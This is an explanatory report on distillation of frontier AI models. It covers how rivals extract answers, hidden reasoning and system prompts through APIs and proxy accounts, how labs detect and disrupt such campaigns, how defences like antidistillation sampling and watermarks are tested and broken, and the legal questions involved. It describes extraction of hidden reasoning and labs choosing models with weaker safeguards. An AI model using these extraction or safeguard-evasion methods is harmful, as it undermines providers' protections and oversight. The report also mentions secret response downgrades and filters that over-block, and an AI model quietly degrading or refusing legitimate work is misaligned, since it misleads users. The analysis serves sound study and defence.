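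Those errors might be larger for a commercial model. The largest model tested had 30 billion parameters, about a hundredth of Kimi K3's total, and the team ran the models on its own machines, where response times vary less than on a busy public service.

A typical estimate took about 400 billion tokens, most of them input. At the $3 per million that Moonshot charges for Kimi K3's input, those tokens would cost $1.2 million. The same money would buy 80 billion tokens of Kimi K3's answers, four times the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. A rival with that budget would gain much more by training on those answers.

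Recovering the last layer without the ambiguity is harder. Just before its last layer, a model rescales its numbers to a fixed length, which places them on a sphere. The last layer then stretches and turns the sphere into an ellipse with thousands of dimensions. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025) calculates that finding this ellipse for a model of 70 billion parameters would take about 33.6 million samples of its output, which would cost over $16 million at September 2025 prices. Fitting the ellipse to the samples would then take thousands of years with known methods. The researchers extrapolated that time from much smaller cases and warn against taking it literally, but the work grows with the sixth power of the width, so faster computers would not help much.

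A model's ellipse can also serve as a signature, because anyone who knows it can check whether a list of probabilities came from that model. Finlayson and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold the ellipses and settle disputes over which company's model produced a harmful output. The check works only on complete lists of probabilities, so it cannot show that a rival trained on a model's text.

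Researchers disagree about how much providers now return. Finlayson and colleagues wrote in October 2025 that OpenAI was the only major provider still returning probabilities, and only for a handful of models. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists Google's Gemini and several OpenAI models as returning the scores of the 20 most likely tokens. The API that Ellis and colleagues assumed is therefore stricter than some real ones.

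### Why the labs hid the reasoning

Reasoning text is far more useful to a rival than a model's width. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, on 12 September, and customers saw only a model-written summary of its reasoning. OpenAI cited user experience, competitive advantage and the option of monitoring the reasoning as its reasons for hiding the full text.

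The third reason was that OpenAI wanted to read a model's reasoning for signs that it was, for example, manipulating a user. That works only if OpenAI does not train the model to make its reasoning presentable, and unpolished reasoning may contain things that OpenAI would not want customers to read. The company acknowledged that hiding the reasoning had disadvantages.

OpenAI cited "competitive advantage" as a reason for hiding o1's reasoning. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took this to mean stopping other companies from training on reasoning that OpenAI had paid to develop. He was unhappy with the decision because developers who build on a model want to see how it reached an answer. They also pay for the hidden tokens.

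Google and Anthropic at first showed their models' reasoning in full. In early 2025 the research project s1 fine-tuned an open model of 32 billion parameters on just 1,000 questions paired with Gemini's reasoning. The resulting model did about as well on contest maths as an early version of o1. Both companies switched to showing summaries that year. Interconnects suggests that Google probably did so for fear of distillation. Anthropic says summaries make stolen transcripts less useful for training another model.

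Reasoning traces are more useful than answers for training a student model because they show the steps to a result and are much longer, which gives the student more to learn from. Developers therefore routinely build training sets from them. *Learning from Partial Chain-of-Thought via Truncated-Reasoning Self-Distillation* (2026) describes the standard set as prompts, reasoning traces and answers. It also notes that students can pick up their teacher's habit of reasoning at unnecessary length.

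Summaries of a model's reasoning reveal more than its answers alone but less than the full reasoning. *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces* (2026) found that student models trained on detailed reasoning text did better in maths, science and coding than those trained on a model's answers and summaries. A lab that shows only summaries therefore withholds something useful, although outsiders have sometimes recovered the hidden reasoning or a usable substitute for it.

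It is unclear how much labs have protected themselves by hiding their models' reasoning traces. OpenAI accused DeepSeek of extracting o1's reasoning through the API, according to Interconnects, and DeepSeek released R1 only four months after o1. But R1-Zero had learned to reason without worked examples, so a capable lab could have built a reasoning model without seeing o1's traces. Moonshot's API now returns Kimi K3's full reasoning, so hiding traces protects a lab only where its model reasons better than Kimi K3.

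### System prompts, speed and price

Probabilities can also reveal text that the user did not write. Companies usually put their own instructions, called a system prompt, before each customer's request, and these affect how likely the model is to choose each word. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025) studied how to recover the hidden prompt from those probabilities. *What do your logits know?* found that even a short list of top scores contained more information about a model's input than expected, including background details.

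A leaked system prompt is a minor loss for a lab. It is a few pages of instructions that any competitor could write, and Anthropic has published the system prompts for its Claude apps since 2024. A small company whose whole product is a carefully written prompt for someone else's model has more to lose.

Outsiders also try to infer a closed model's size, usually from its price and speed, because a larger model costs more to run and produces text more slowly on the same hardware. The Decoder's *Large language models aren't so large anymore, AI analysts estimate* describes how Epoch AI did this for GPT-4o, which wrote 100 to 150 tokens a second and cost $10 per million tokens. Epoch AI concluded that GPT-4o was far smaller than the original GPT-4, which reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters. But price also depends on the provider's profit margin, and speed also depends on its chips and how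 many requests it handles together.

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tried to avoid those problems by testing factual recall. A model can't deduce the year an obscure museum opened, so it must store that fact in its weights, and a larger model has room for more such facts. Li asked 1,400 questions of varying obscurity, plotted open models' scores against their known sizes, and used the resulting line to estimate the sizes of closed models.

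The first version of Li's paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, a figure that spread widely on social media. Two researchers then reran Li's code for *Sanity checking Incompressible Knowledge Probes*. They found that 131 of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers, and that the code scored small models more generously than the paper said. Correcting both problems lowered the estimate to about 1.5 trillion, which they did not trust either. Li replied that reasonable choices of settings could put GPT-5.5 anywhere from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion, and conceded that the method could not yet size closed models reliably. The revised paper gives ranges of about threefold in either direction. The older method of estimating size from price and speed is still better, since by Li's own account its estimates are uncertain by a factor of two or more.

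Response times can give clues to a model's design as well as its size. A standard transformer compares each token of a prompt with all the earlier ones, so doubling the prompt's length roughly quadruples this work. OpenAI charges more for requests above 272,000 tokens and Anthropic does not, which made Epoch AI wonder whether their models handle long prompts differently. Epoch AI's *Long context latency scaling GPT vs Claude* measured how long each model took to begin its reply.

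| Model | Delay from 10,000 extra tokens, in a prompt of 100,000 | The same, in a prompt of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.071 seconds | 0.216 seconds |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.136 seconds | 0.324 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.129 seconds | 0.129 seconds |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.218 seconds | 0.218 seconds |

As prompts grew, each extra piece of text added more delay for the GPT models but the same delay for Sonnet. The Opus measurements were noisier. Epoch AI infers that Anthropic's models rely much less than OpenAI's on comparing every token with every other. It also found that the part of the delay that grows with the square of the prompt's length was 59 per cent smaller in GPT-6.1 Sol than in GPT-6 Sol, so OpenAI probably changed either the model or how it runs the model.

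A competitor could learn from this that Anthropic considers a design that uses less computation good enough for its best models, which is useful to know before spending money on experiments. But several such designs are already public, including Kimi K3's, which uses the full comparison in only one layer out of four. The timings do not show which design Anthropic chose or how it kept the quality high.

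### What customers tell the provider

A provider receives every request in full, including those from its competitors, so it can see research that their papers and product launches would not reveal. Anthropic learned this way of MiniMax's unreleased model, and of Alibaba's work on model designs and on the environments in which its models practise tasks. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software, then launch and monitor its training runs.

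Zhipu revealed even more. Before Zhipu released GLM 5.3, Anthropic could see that its researchers were turning public lists of software flaws into hacking exercises and collecting solutions from another American lab's best model. Anthropic could also see that they chose the models they used because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

RAND's warning about a lab's own coding assistant applies even more to a competitor's, because using one sends research outside the company. A lab defeats the purpose of dividing up its research if it lets staff paste code into a rival's model.

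Customers can reveal their work to an AI company without knowing they are using its model. When DeepSeek forwarded some of its users' requests to Claude, an employee of a Chinese technology company sent Anthropic the full specifications and strategic objectives of a flagship AI programme. Work that Moonshot forwarded from an engineer at a large state-owned enterprise contained internal code and working credentials from several major Chinese companies. A scientist in a national research programme used Claude to write quarterly progress reports on redesigning toxins. Anthropic expects AI companies to keep gaining "visibility into real-world use that even governments and intergovernmental organizations lack."

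A provider can still miss what a customer is doing. The studio that used Claude to run fake dating profiles had written instructions that looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. A provider also has to examine its traffic to learn from it. Anthropic investigated the Chinese labs because it suspected them of breaking its rules, and it has an interest in publishing what it found. It has much less reason to publish what it learns from customers who follow the rules.

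Those customers have to trust the provider not to use what they send. That trust was at issue in September 2026 in a dispute over credit for solving the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous mathematical problem about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI had published a solution that about 10,000 AI agents found in 88 hours. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, said OpenAI had taken up their method after hearing of their unpublished work. Buckmaster had also been using OpenAI's coding tool. OpenAI denied having seen the work and said that his prompts from the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

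OpenAI's answer about the prompts covers only their use in training. Prompts could also help a provider if its staff read them, or simply learned from them that a respected mathematician thought a certain approach would work. AlphaFold 2 and o1 both showed how quickly others can follow once they know something is possible. Buckmaster cannot check what happened inside OpenAI, and OpenAI would find it hard to prove that nobody read the prompts.

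## Whether outputs can be protected while the service stays useful

Labs can make copying slower and more expensive without spoiling their service, mainly by hiding a model's reasoning and closing accounts that work together. No lab has found a way to sell good answers that a rival cannot learn from. A request for Claude to fix a bug might come from a programmer with a broken program or from a lab that wants a worked example of bug-fixing, and the best answer is the same either way. Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues conclude in *Asking Back* (2026) that a provider cannot block this kind of collection "in any deployable sense".

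Providers can still control who gets an account, look for accounts that act together, change the text they send out, or mark it so that they can recognise it later in a rival's model.

### Keeping rivals out

Anthropic does not support the use of Claude in China, Russia or Iran. When its systems detect such use or signs of resale, they can ask users to verify their identity, and Anthropic bans the accounts that fail. These checks make each fake account more expensive, but resellers also use API keys stolen from real companies, which would pass an identity check.

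Closing accounts also has a limited effect. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to another pool. Anthropic now tries to work out which organisation is behind a group of proxy accounts so it can act against the whole group.

A rival can also split its requests among several providers, so that each sees only a small part of the campaign. The US agencies therefore want AI labs, cloud companies and API resellers to share network addresses, query volumes and timing patterns, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). That would go beyond what the leading labs already share through the Frontier Model Forum. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) notes that the agencies did not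 specify who would organise a wider exchange or what legal protection its members would have.

Sharing helps less if some providers guard their models poorly, because a rival can move to an easier target, as Zhipu did after giving up on Fable. IAPS proposes that NIST, the US standards agency, lead work on minimum defences for the whole industry. A single lab's models have the same problem, because cloud companies also sell access to them. In September, OpenAI was still working to extend its own service's protections to the copies of its models that partners host.

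The most reliable way to protect a model's outputs is to keep the model off the market, as Anthropic has done with Mythos, but that gives up most of the service.

### Finding a campaign across thousands of accounts

A copying campaign can generate an enormous amount of traffic without any one account standing out. Figures from Anthropic and OpenAI show how much traffic per account varies.

| Campaign in 2026 | Accounts | Requests | Average per account |
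|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 860 in a day |
| Moonshot, relayed customer requests | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | 56 in ten days |
| Attempts to extract OpenAI's hidden reasoning, late July | over 4,000 | 16,000 | about 4 |

An Alibaba account sent a request every 100 seconds, day and night. The agencies list such constant use as a warning sign, along with new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits, but a software company that leaves coding agents running overnight might produce similar traffic. A Moonshot account sent fewer than six requests a day, like a casual user. Anthropic could only have found accounts like that by noticing what they had in common.

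OpenAI found the July campaign because its requests shared a pattern. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*, the activity began at low volume on 1 July and peaked on 24 and 25 July, and OpenAI had fully disrupted it by 28 July. OpenAI said people associated with Moonshot were at the centre of the campaign but was not sure that all the operators were working together. Moonshot denied in July that it had created Kimi K3 by distillation.

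Both companies also use classifiers, programs that judge whether a request is an attempt at extraction. In October, Anthropic put its safeguards' false positive rate at under 0.1 per cent, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. Anthropic compared their strength to that of the safeguards that stop Claude from helping to build bioweapons. Even at that low rate, a provider handling a billion honest requests a day could wrongly flag up to a million of them, a third of the number Alibaba sent on its busiest day. The burden on honest users also depends on whether the rate refers to requests or to accounts, and on whether the same heavy users are flagged repeatedly.

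### Protecting the hidden reasoning

Detection doesn't work on text that a reseller has already saved, so labs also limit what the text contains. They protect the reasoning most because it is the most useful part for training a student model.

Hiding a model's reasoning is harder than leaving it out of the reply, because a model working through a long task needs its earlier reasoning at each new step. OpenAI therefore sends the customer's software an encrypted copy, which the software returns with the next request. The customer cannot read the copy, but the model can, and outsiders found ways to get models to reveal its contents, as independent researchers showed in July with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. After the companies acknowledged their report, the researchers could no longer do this.

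OpenAI and Anthropic have since tied the reasoning more closely to the conversation that produced it. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which stops new API accounts from changing the messages, instructions or tools that come before Claude's reasoning. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 公布反蒸馏防护进展*, OpenAI's API discards GPT-6.2 Astra's reasoning if someone changes an earlier message, and older models with weaker protection cannot read the newer models' reasoning.

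In November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* reported tests in which automated attackers could adapt to its models' defences. Their average success rate at recovering reasoning from an earlier request was 54.0 per cent against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and 0.2 per cent against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning from the current request, the rate fell from 22.9 to 0.9 per cent. These are large improvements, but OpenAI tested only six attacking models, which it chose itself. A low average can also hide one method that works reliably, which would be enough for a rival.

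Anthropic measured real traffic and said in October that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before, though it can count only the extraction it notices. Even a hundredfold cut could leave a useful amount. Alibaba's 151 million exchanges came to about 1.5 trillion tokens at the low end of the estimates. A hundredth of that is 15 billion, three-quarters the size of Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. The 1.5 trillion covers whole exchanges, so the reasoning alone would be smaller.

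OpenAI also tested how much a rival loses when it cannot see the reasoning. It trained two copies of one student model on a teacher's work in coding and defensive cybersecurity. One copy's training data included the teacher's exact reasoning, while the other's included only the answers, summaries and tool use that a customer sees. After supervised fine-tuning, the copy trained with the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. After further reinforcement learning, it was ahead only at the highest level of computing OpenAI tested and behind at lower levels, according to OKDIARIO's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026).

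OpenAI sees this as evidence that protecting reasoning can limit the spread of hacking skills. The result also supports Lambert's view that a rival's outputs help most at the start of post-training, since the student's own reinforcement learning made up for much of what it had not seen. A lab that hides its models' reasoning probably slows its rivals somewhat and makes them use more computing, but a rival with a good training operation can recover.

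### Text that teaches badly

Some researchers have tried to make model outputs useful to read but poor as training data for other models. The best-known method is antidistillation sampling, which Savani and colleagues introduced in 2025.

The provider keeps a small model, called a proxy, to stand in for the unknown student. Before the teacher writes each word, the provider estimates how much worse the proxy would do on some task if it trained on that word. It adds this estimate to the word's usual score:

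score(w) = log q(w) + λ · harm(w)

Here q(w) is the teacher's own probability for the word w, and λ sets the strength of the defence. At λ = 0 the model writes normally.

In the earlier example, the teacher gives "tea" a probability of 0.7, "coffee" 0.2 and "water" 0.1. If the harm is 1 for "coffee" and 0 for the others, and λ is 0.5, the new probabilities are 0.62 for "tea", 0.29 for "coffee" and 0.09 for "water". Every sentence still makes sense, but the text now slightly favours words that make worse training data. The reader also gets a slightly different answer from the one the teacher would have given.

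Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, tested the method on the same models its inventors had used. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning, the proxy was a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the student was Llama-3.2-3B. The training set was 5,231 school maths problems from GSM8K. In the settings where the teacher still got at least 70 per cent of the problems right, the defence cut the student's accuracy by about 40 per cent and the teacher's by about 20 per cent.

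Few customers would accept a maths model that had lost a fifth of its accuracy to make its outputs less useful for training other models. Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) report in *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* that protection strong enough to hurt a student model trained on the outputs can also make the text unnatural or incoherent.

Ma and colleagues have a second model rewrite the teacher's reasoning while keeping the answer correct, so the teacher itself doesn't change. To find a good instruction for the second model, they had a program propose several and trained proxy students on text rewritten under each one. They gave the highest scores to the instructions that lowered the students' accuracy most, and the program used the scores to propose better ones.

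On reasoning benchmarks, the best version reduced student models' accuracy by up to 61.3 per cent, while the teacher's accuracy stayed the same or improved. Stronger students lost more, perhaps because they are better at learning the flawed reasoning. If that held for students the size of Kimi K3, the method would work best against the rivals that worry the labs most, but nobody has published a test on models that large.

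The method is less useful to the leading American labs than its results suggest, because they already withhold their models' full reasoning. It might let them show more of that reasoning again. But a customer who read the rewritten version to check an answer would be reading text that another model had written to be poor training material, instead of the original reasoning.

### How the defences did in independent tests

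*DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) compared nine simpler defences under the same conditions. The teacher model, Qwen3-14B, answered 10,000 prompts covering maths, code and general requests. Jiang applied each defence to the answers, fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the result, and compared that copy with one trained on the unaltered answers.

| Defence | What the provider does | Effect on the student |
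|---|---|---|
| Paraphrasing, three strengths | Has another model reword the answers | None that was consistent; 69.4% on maths at full strength, against 67.8% with no defence |
| Wrong answers in 5, 15 or 30% of replies | Replaces correct answers with plausible mistakes | Conversation score fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10 at the highest rate; little change in maths or code |
| Removing the working | Returns only the final answer | Maths fell from 67.8% to 31.4%; no harm to code |
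| Cutting answers short, two limits | Stops at 512 or 1,024 tokens | Very little |

Jiang tested nine defences on three benchmarks each, giving 27 results. Only one showed substantial protection: removing the working lowered the student's score on maths. In the other 26, the student kept at least 93 per cent of the score it would have had without the defence. The student's coding score did not suffer because a finished program already contains the reasoning that a student needs. Anthropic says coding is one of the skills that Alibaba, Moonshot and MiniMax were after, so the defence that worked best in Jiang's test would not have protected something those labs wanted.

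The experiment has weaknesses. The student and teacher came from the same family of models, and the judge that scored conversation was the model the student had started from. The student was also already capable, and if it learned little from the unaltered answers, even a good defence would have looked useless. Small differences in score are not meaningful either. Students trained with 30 per cent wrong answers scored 93.9 per cent on code against 91.5, a difference of four problems out of 164.

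Jiang's result for paraphrasing is compatible with Ma and colleagues' success with rewriting because the rewriting models had different instructions. Jiang's second model was told to reword the text and keep it correct, so student models could still learn from it. Ma and colleagues chose instructions for how much they harmed student models.

Jiang tested the simplest possible rival, one that asks each question once and trains on the unaltered replies. Any defence that fails against this rival should also fail against a cleverer one, but stopping it does not show that a defence would stop a cleverer one. Libon and colleagues found that most studies reporting a successful defence had also assumed the simple rival. They argue that before claiming a defence works, a researcher should state how many requests the attacker can send, how many different questions it has, and which features of the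 API it can use.

They then changed these assumptions for antidistillation sampling. A rival that cleaned up the collected text on its own machines, without sending any more requests, trained a student that did significantly better than the inventors had reported. The researchers wanted to show that small, realistic changes could reverse the conclusion about whether a defence works, not to find the strongest attack. A provider that read only the original result would overestimate its protection.

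Defences in neighbouring fields have also repeatedly passed their original tests and then failed against stronger attackers. This happened with defences meant to protect image classifiers from doctored pictures, artists' work from imitation, and chatbots from manipulation.

### Marks that a copied model inherits

A lab that cannot stop others from copying its model's outputs may still be able to prove that they did. The usual method is a watermark, a pattern in the model's choice of words that readers don't notice but a test can detect. In one common scheme, the provider uses a secret key and the last few words of the text to split the vocabulary into "green" and "red" lists, with a new split for each word. It then slightly raises the scores of the green words, so the finished text contains more of them than chance would produce.

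A student trained on that text picks up a weaker version of the habit. To test a suspect model, the provider gives it many different openings and counts how often its next word is green. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, give a cautious formula for the chance that an innocent model would score so high:

p = exp( −2n(g − γ)² )

Here n is the number of openings, g is the share of green words the suspect chose, and γ is the share expected by chance. Suppose half of all words are green and the suspect picks one 53 per cent of the time. With 500 openings, p is 0.41, which is too high to count as evidence. With 5,000 openings, p is about 1 in 8,000.

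A stronger watermark is easier to detect but makes the text worse, because it sometimes pushes the model towards an odd word. Xu and colleagues reduced this problem by using a proxy model to favour green words that a student would be likely to adopt anyway. On GSM8K, with the teacher equally accurate under both methods, this lowered the average p-value from 0.09 to 0.01. A lab that made accusations at 0.01 would still wrongly accuse one innocent model in a hundred.

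In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues at Meta (2026) set a stricter standard, allowing one false accusation per thousand. They used a watermark that leaves the teacher model's overall probabilities unchanged, so in principle customers get the same quality.

Their detector resembles the method that Morris and colleagues used to find stand-ins for a model's training data. It takes the suspect model's answers to a set of maths problems and calculates which way training on them would push the weights of a small probe model. It does the same with the teacher's watermarked text, once with the real key and once with each of many decoy keys that the teacher never used. After removing the directions that any maths training produces, it checks which key's text pushes the probe in the direction closest to that of the suspect's answers. With 999 decoys, the real key has a one-in-a-thousand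 chance of coming first by luck.

The team tried this on 1,200 student models that had learned from the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. When the watermark depended on one preceding token, the new detector caught 79 per cent of them and the best earlier detector caught 29 per cent. When it depended on three, the figures were 45 and 1.3 per cent. The watermark survived compression of the student and further reinforcement learning. More training on unmarked text made it harder to detect from a model's answers, but anyone who could download the weights could still find it there easily. Moonshot publishes Kimi K3's weights, so Anthropic could look for a watermark in them.

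According to Chang and colleagues, Anthropic has watermarked text from the Claude models it has released since August 2026. The campaigns for which it has published counts ended in July and mostly targeted older models, so a watermark cannot settle those accusations. It could settle later ones, although the largest student model in Meta's tests was far smaller than Kimi K3, with 8.2 billion parameters against 2.8 trillion. Even then, a watermark would show that a model had learned from Claude's text, but not whether its maker had used false accounts, bought transcripts or collected text that Claude's users had posted online.

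Marks can also be facts or habits. Ma and colleagues used their rewriting method to plant an arbitrary association in the reasoning, so that a student trained on it gives a particular response to a particular cue. They could detect this with a few questions and almost no false alarms. Yang and colleagues instructed a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to end its answers with a follow-up question, then trained small students from three model families on the answers. The students asked such questions 45 to 89 per cent as often as the teacher, depending on the family. In a study with 20 people, a version that asked in about a fifth of its answers scored nearly the same as the ordinary model.

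Many chatbots ask follow-up questions, so that habit would be weak evidence that a model with an unknown training history was trained on a lab's outputs. A stranger habit would be better evidence, but it would be more likely to annoy customers or attract the rival's attention.

### What honest users lose

The most troubling proposal is to alter answers in secret. The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend that companies "subtly alter responses" when they suspect distillation. A provider might limit the depth of the reasoning, vary the style, reach a correct answer by a different path, or switch the account to a weaker model without telling its owner. The agencies want providers to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators when a model changes, but a provider would first have to know which accounts belong to those people.

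SecureWorld notes that it is hard to tell a distillation campaign from a large business customer or someone running benchmarks, and that heavy users may now reasonably wonder whether they are getting a worse service. Secrecy is useful because a rival that knew its service had been made worse would go elsewhere. But the agencies say the Chinese companies have sophisticated systems for checking the quality of what they collect. A rival might therefore notice a weaker model when an ordinary customer would not, and that customer would keep paying full price for it.

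Jiang's results make the trade-off between protection and usefulness look worse. Varying the style and the path to a correct answer is close to what his paraphraser did, and the paraphraser gave no protection. Less reasoning made the student model worse at maths but not at code. The agencies also suggest adding random noise to outputs, a technique called differential privacy, but concede that stronger versions make a model less accurate.

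Accounts differ on how much Anthropic already does in secret. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026) reports that Fable 5 is deliberately unhelpful when it detects distillation. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay critical of Anthropic, says that Anthropic openly switches to the older Opus model in such cases. It objects instead to secret limits on work that Anthropic classes as frontier AI development. Its author argues that this category has no clear border with ordinary AI research, including safety research, and that Anthropic's filters have a history of blocking too much. Libon and colleagues cite leaked source code for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which showed that its sessions silently received descriptions of tools that do not exist. A rival that trained on recordings of those sessions would teach its model to use these imaginary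 tools. This barely affects honest users, but Anthropic had not told its users.

Announcing downgrades would be fairer, and a wrongly accused customer could appeal. A rival would also learn when to switch accounts, though one that tests its data for quality can probably detect the downgrade anyway.

Customers lose some privacy too. To find accounts that work together, a provider has to compare what its customers send, when and from where. The details that the agencies want companies to exchange describe not only the suspect but also honest customers who share a network or a reseller with the suspect. Identity checks are a minor nuisance for most people, but a serious problem for someone with good reason not to give an AI company their passport. None of the labs has published a count of the honest customers it has banned.

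Hiding a model's reasoning hurts researchers outside the labs as well as the paying developers whose complaint Willison voiced. These researchers cannot check the reasoning for signs of deception and must rely on the company to do it. The new protections also restrict what developers can build. Developers often edit earlier messages for innocent reasons, such as shortening a long conversation, and with GPT-6.2 Astra they now lose the reasoning that followed.

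A lab could give vetted researchers access to its models' full reasoning under contract. That would restore outside scrutiny at little risk, but would not help small developers whose programs have gone wrong.

### What a convincing demonstration would need

The labs' best figures measure how often attackers extract hidden reasoning. A rival cares about how good its model becomes, so a convincing test would have to train a model on the outputs and measure the result. An outside team, such as the US government's testing centre CAISI, would get a large open-weight model, a fixed number of requests and full knowledge of the defences. The team could adapt its methods and would finish training with its own reinforcement learning, as a real rival would.

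The team could run the comparison proposed earlier, between students of a closed teacher and students of a freely downloadable one, and add a student trained on the protected outputs. OpenAI's cybersecurity study comes closest to this, but OpenAI ran it on its own models and compared only two kinds of text.

Along with the results, the provider would have to publish the teacher's accuracy with the defence switched on and the share of honest accounts the defence had blocked or downgraded, with a separate figure for the heaviest users. If the student trained on protected outputs was no better than the one trained on the free model's outputs, the provider would have protected everything that a rival could not already get for free.

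## Which kinds of copying the law treats as theft

In American law, taking a lab's weights or internal documents is theft, while using a published method is lawful unless someone has patented it. The law on training on a rival's outputs is unsettled, and Tishler (2026), in *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, knew of no published court decision directly on the point. A company that buys a rival's answers under its own name and trains on them has probably broken a contract and nothing more. A company that uses false accounts to get around a ban may have committed a crime by doing so, but not by training on the answers.

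### Ideas, documents and weights

A lab that publishes a method can no longer claim it as a trade secret, so it needs a patent to control who uses it. Google has patented both the transformer and distillation in its original sense, yet other labs use both every day. Rivals may also work out a secret method for themselves, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the main federal civil statute, treats reverse engineering and independent discovery as lawful. The Act therefore did not prohibit academics from building RoseTTAFold from hints about AlphaFold 2.

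Information counts as a trade secret if it has economic value because competitors don't know it and can't easily find it out, and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. Tishler thinks frontier weights and training methods easily qualify. Someone who steals them can face a civil suit and prosecution under the Economic Espionage Act. The maximum sentence is 10 years in prison for theft committed for commercial gain and 15 for theft meant to benefit a foreign government. Linwei Ding now stands convicted only of the commercial offence. A thief who breaks into a server to copy the secrets also violates the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main American law against hacking.

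Trade secret protection weakens once a file has spread. Anyone who knew, or had reason to know, that it came from a thief can still be liable, but a model that thousands of strangers have downloaded is hard to describe as secret. The owner may then turn to copyright, as Meta did when it sent takedown notices over LLaMA, but such a claim is uncertain. Hulse, Newby and colleagues point out in *DeepSeek, Model Distillation, and the Future of AI IP Protection* that copyright protects expression, whereas a model consists mostly of numbers.

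Know-how about prompting a model can be a trade secret too. Tishler imagines a senior engineer who leaves a lab knowing which prompts best draw out its model's distinctive abilities, and then runs a competitor's distillation effort. Even if each request to the model were lawful, the lab could argue that the engineer took a trade secret, its method of prompting.

### Copyright and patents

Copyright is the weakest claim a lab has over its model's answers. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that writing a prompt generally does not make a person the author of what a model returns, and a machine cannot be an author. OpenAI's terms also assign the rights in an answer to the customer. Legal Layer's *When Does Distilling GPT Become Theft?*, a guide for developers, says that a company can't easily give people its outputs and then sue them for having them. The customer may have a better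 claim than the lab, because a transcript that a reseller has saved also contains the customer's own questions and code, which a person often wrote.

If the labs did own the text, they would have a decent argument that training a rival model on it is not fair use. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), a federal judge in Delaware held that training a legal search tool on notes from the competing service Westlaw was not fair use, though the case is now on appeal. Judges in cases against Anthropic and Meta found that training on books was highly transformative, which favours fair use. A lab that trains on Claude's answers to compete with Claude looks more like Ross. But Anthropic and Meta rely on a generous reading of fair use when authors sue them, so they would have to argue for a narrower one here.

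Hulse and colleagues, of the law firm Fenwick, are more hopeful about patents. They suggest that a lab could patent a process of using a new kind of teacher model, generating outputs from it and training a student model on them. A patent holder can enforce a patent without using the invention. Hulse and colleagues cite a study in which courts granted permanent injunctions in about four-fifths of the patent suits between competitors that ended in a finding of infringement.

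A lab that wanted to use a patent to stop distillation would face several obstacles. It would have to describe its new teacher model in the patent, and the leading labs stopped publishing such details in 2023. It would also have to detect the infringement, for which Hulse and colleagues suggest watermarks. An American patent mainly covers conduct in the United States, while the training the labs want to stop takes place mostly elsewhere. Sokhansanj adds that distillation does not by itself copy a patented method, and that the frontier labs haven't claimed it does.

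### Terms of service

Breach of contract is the most straightforward claim. OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict customers from using outputs to build competing models, and American courts have enforced similar terms. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), an appeals court upheld a licence inside a software box that limited the buyer's use of a telephone directory, although nobody owned the listings. In *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003), another appeals court upheld a ban on reverse engineering. But in 2024 a federal judge in San Francisco held that X could not use its terms to stop a company from collecting its users' public posts, because that would give X control that copyright law had denied it.

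A lab that won in court might not gain much. Hulse and colleagues think it uncertain that the lab could recover lost profits or obtain an order against the student model. An order to stop using the API would add little, because the lab can close the account without a judge. They also consider trespass to chattels, an old claim for interfering with someone's property. eBay used it in 2000 against a company that scraped its auction listings. The claim usually requires harm to the computer system, and a distiller who pays for each request has arguably caused none.

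A contract also binds only those who accepted it. Legal Layer thinks the hardest distiller to reach is one that trains on text already on the internet, as Vicuna's makers did with conversations that ChatGPT users had posted. A lab is in a similar position with transcripts it buys from a reseller, though it probably has more reason to suspect where they came from.

It is also hard to prove that a defendant trained on a rival's outputs. Tishler expects some defendants to claim that they used the rival's model only to check their own, which is roughly how Elon Musk described xAI's practice. Checking and training can both involve large volumes of structured requests, and the records that distinguish them are on the defendant's computers. A watermark found in the student model would be strong evidence of training.

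### Whether outputs can carry a trade secret

The labs would gain most from winning a trade-secret claim, which could let them recover the profits a rival made from the copied ability and ask a court to stop the rival from using it. Sokhansanj thinks such a claim is very unlikely to succeed on the facts the labs have described. He argues that a distiller never sees the weights or the source code and learns only from what the API returns. The lab sells those outputs to anyone with an account, so it can hardly claim to have kept them secret.

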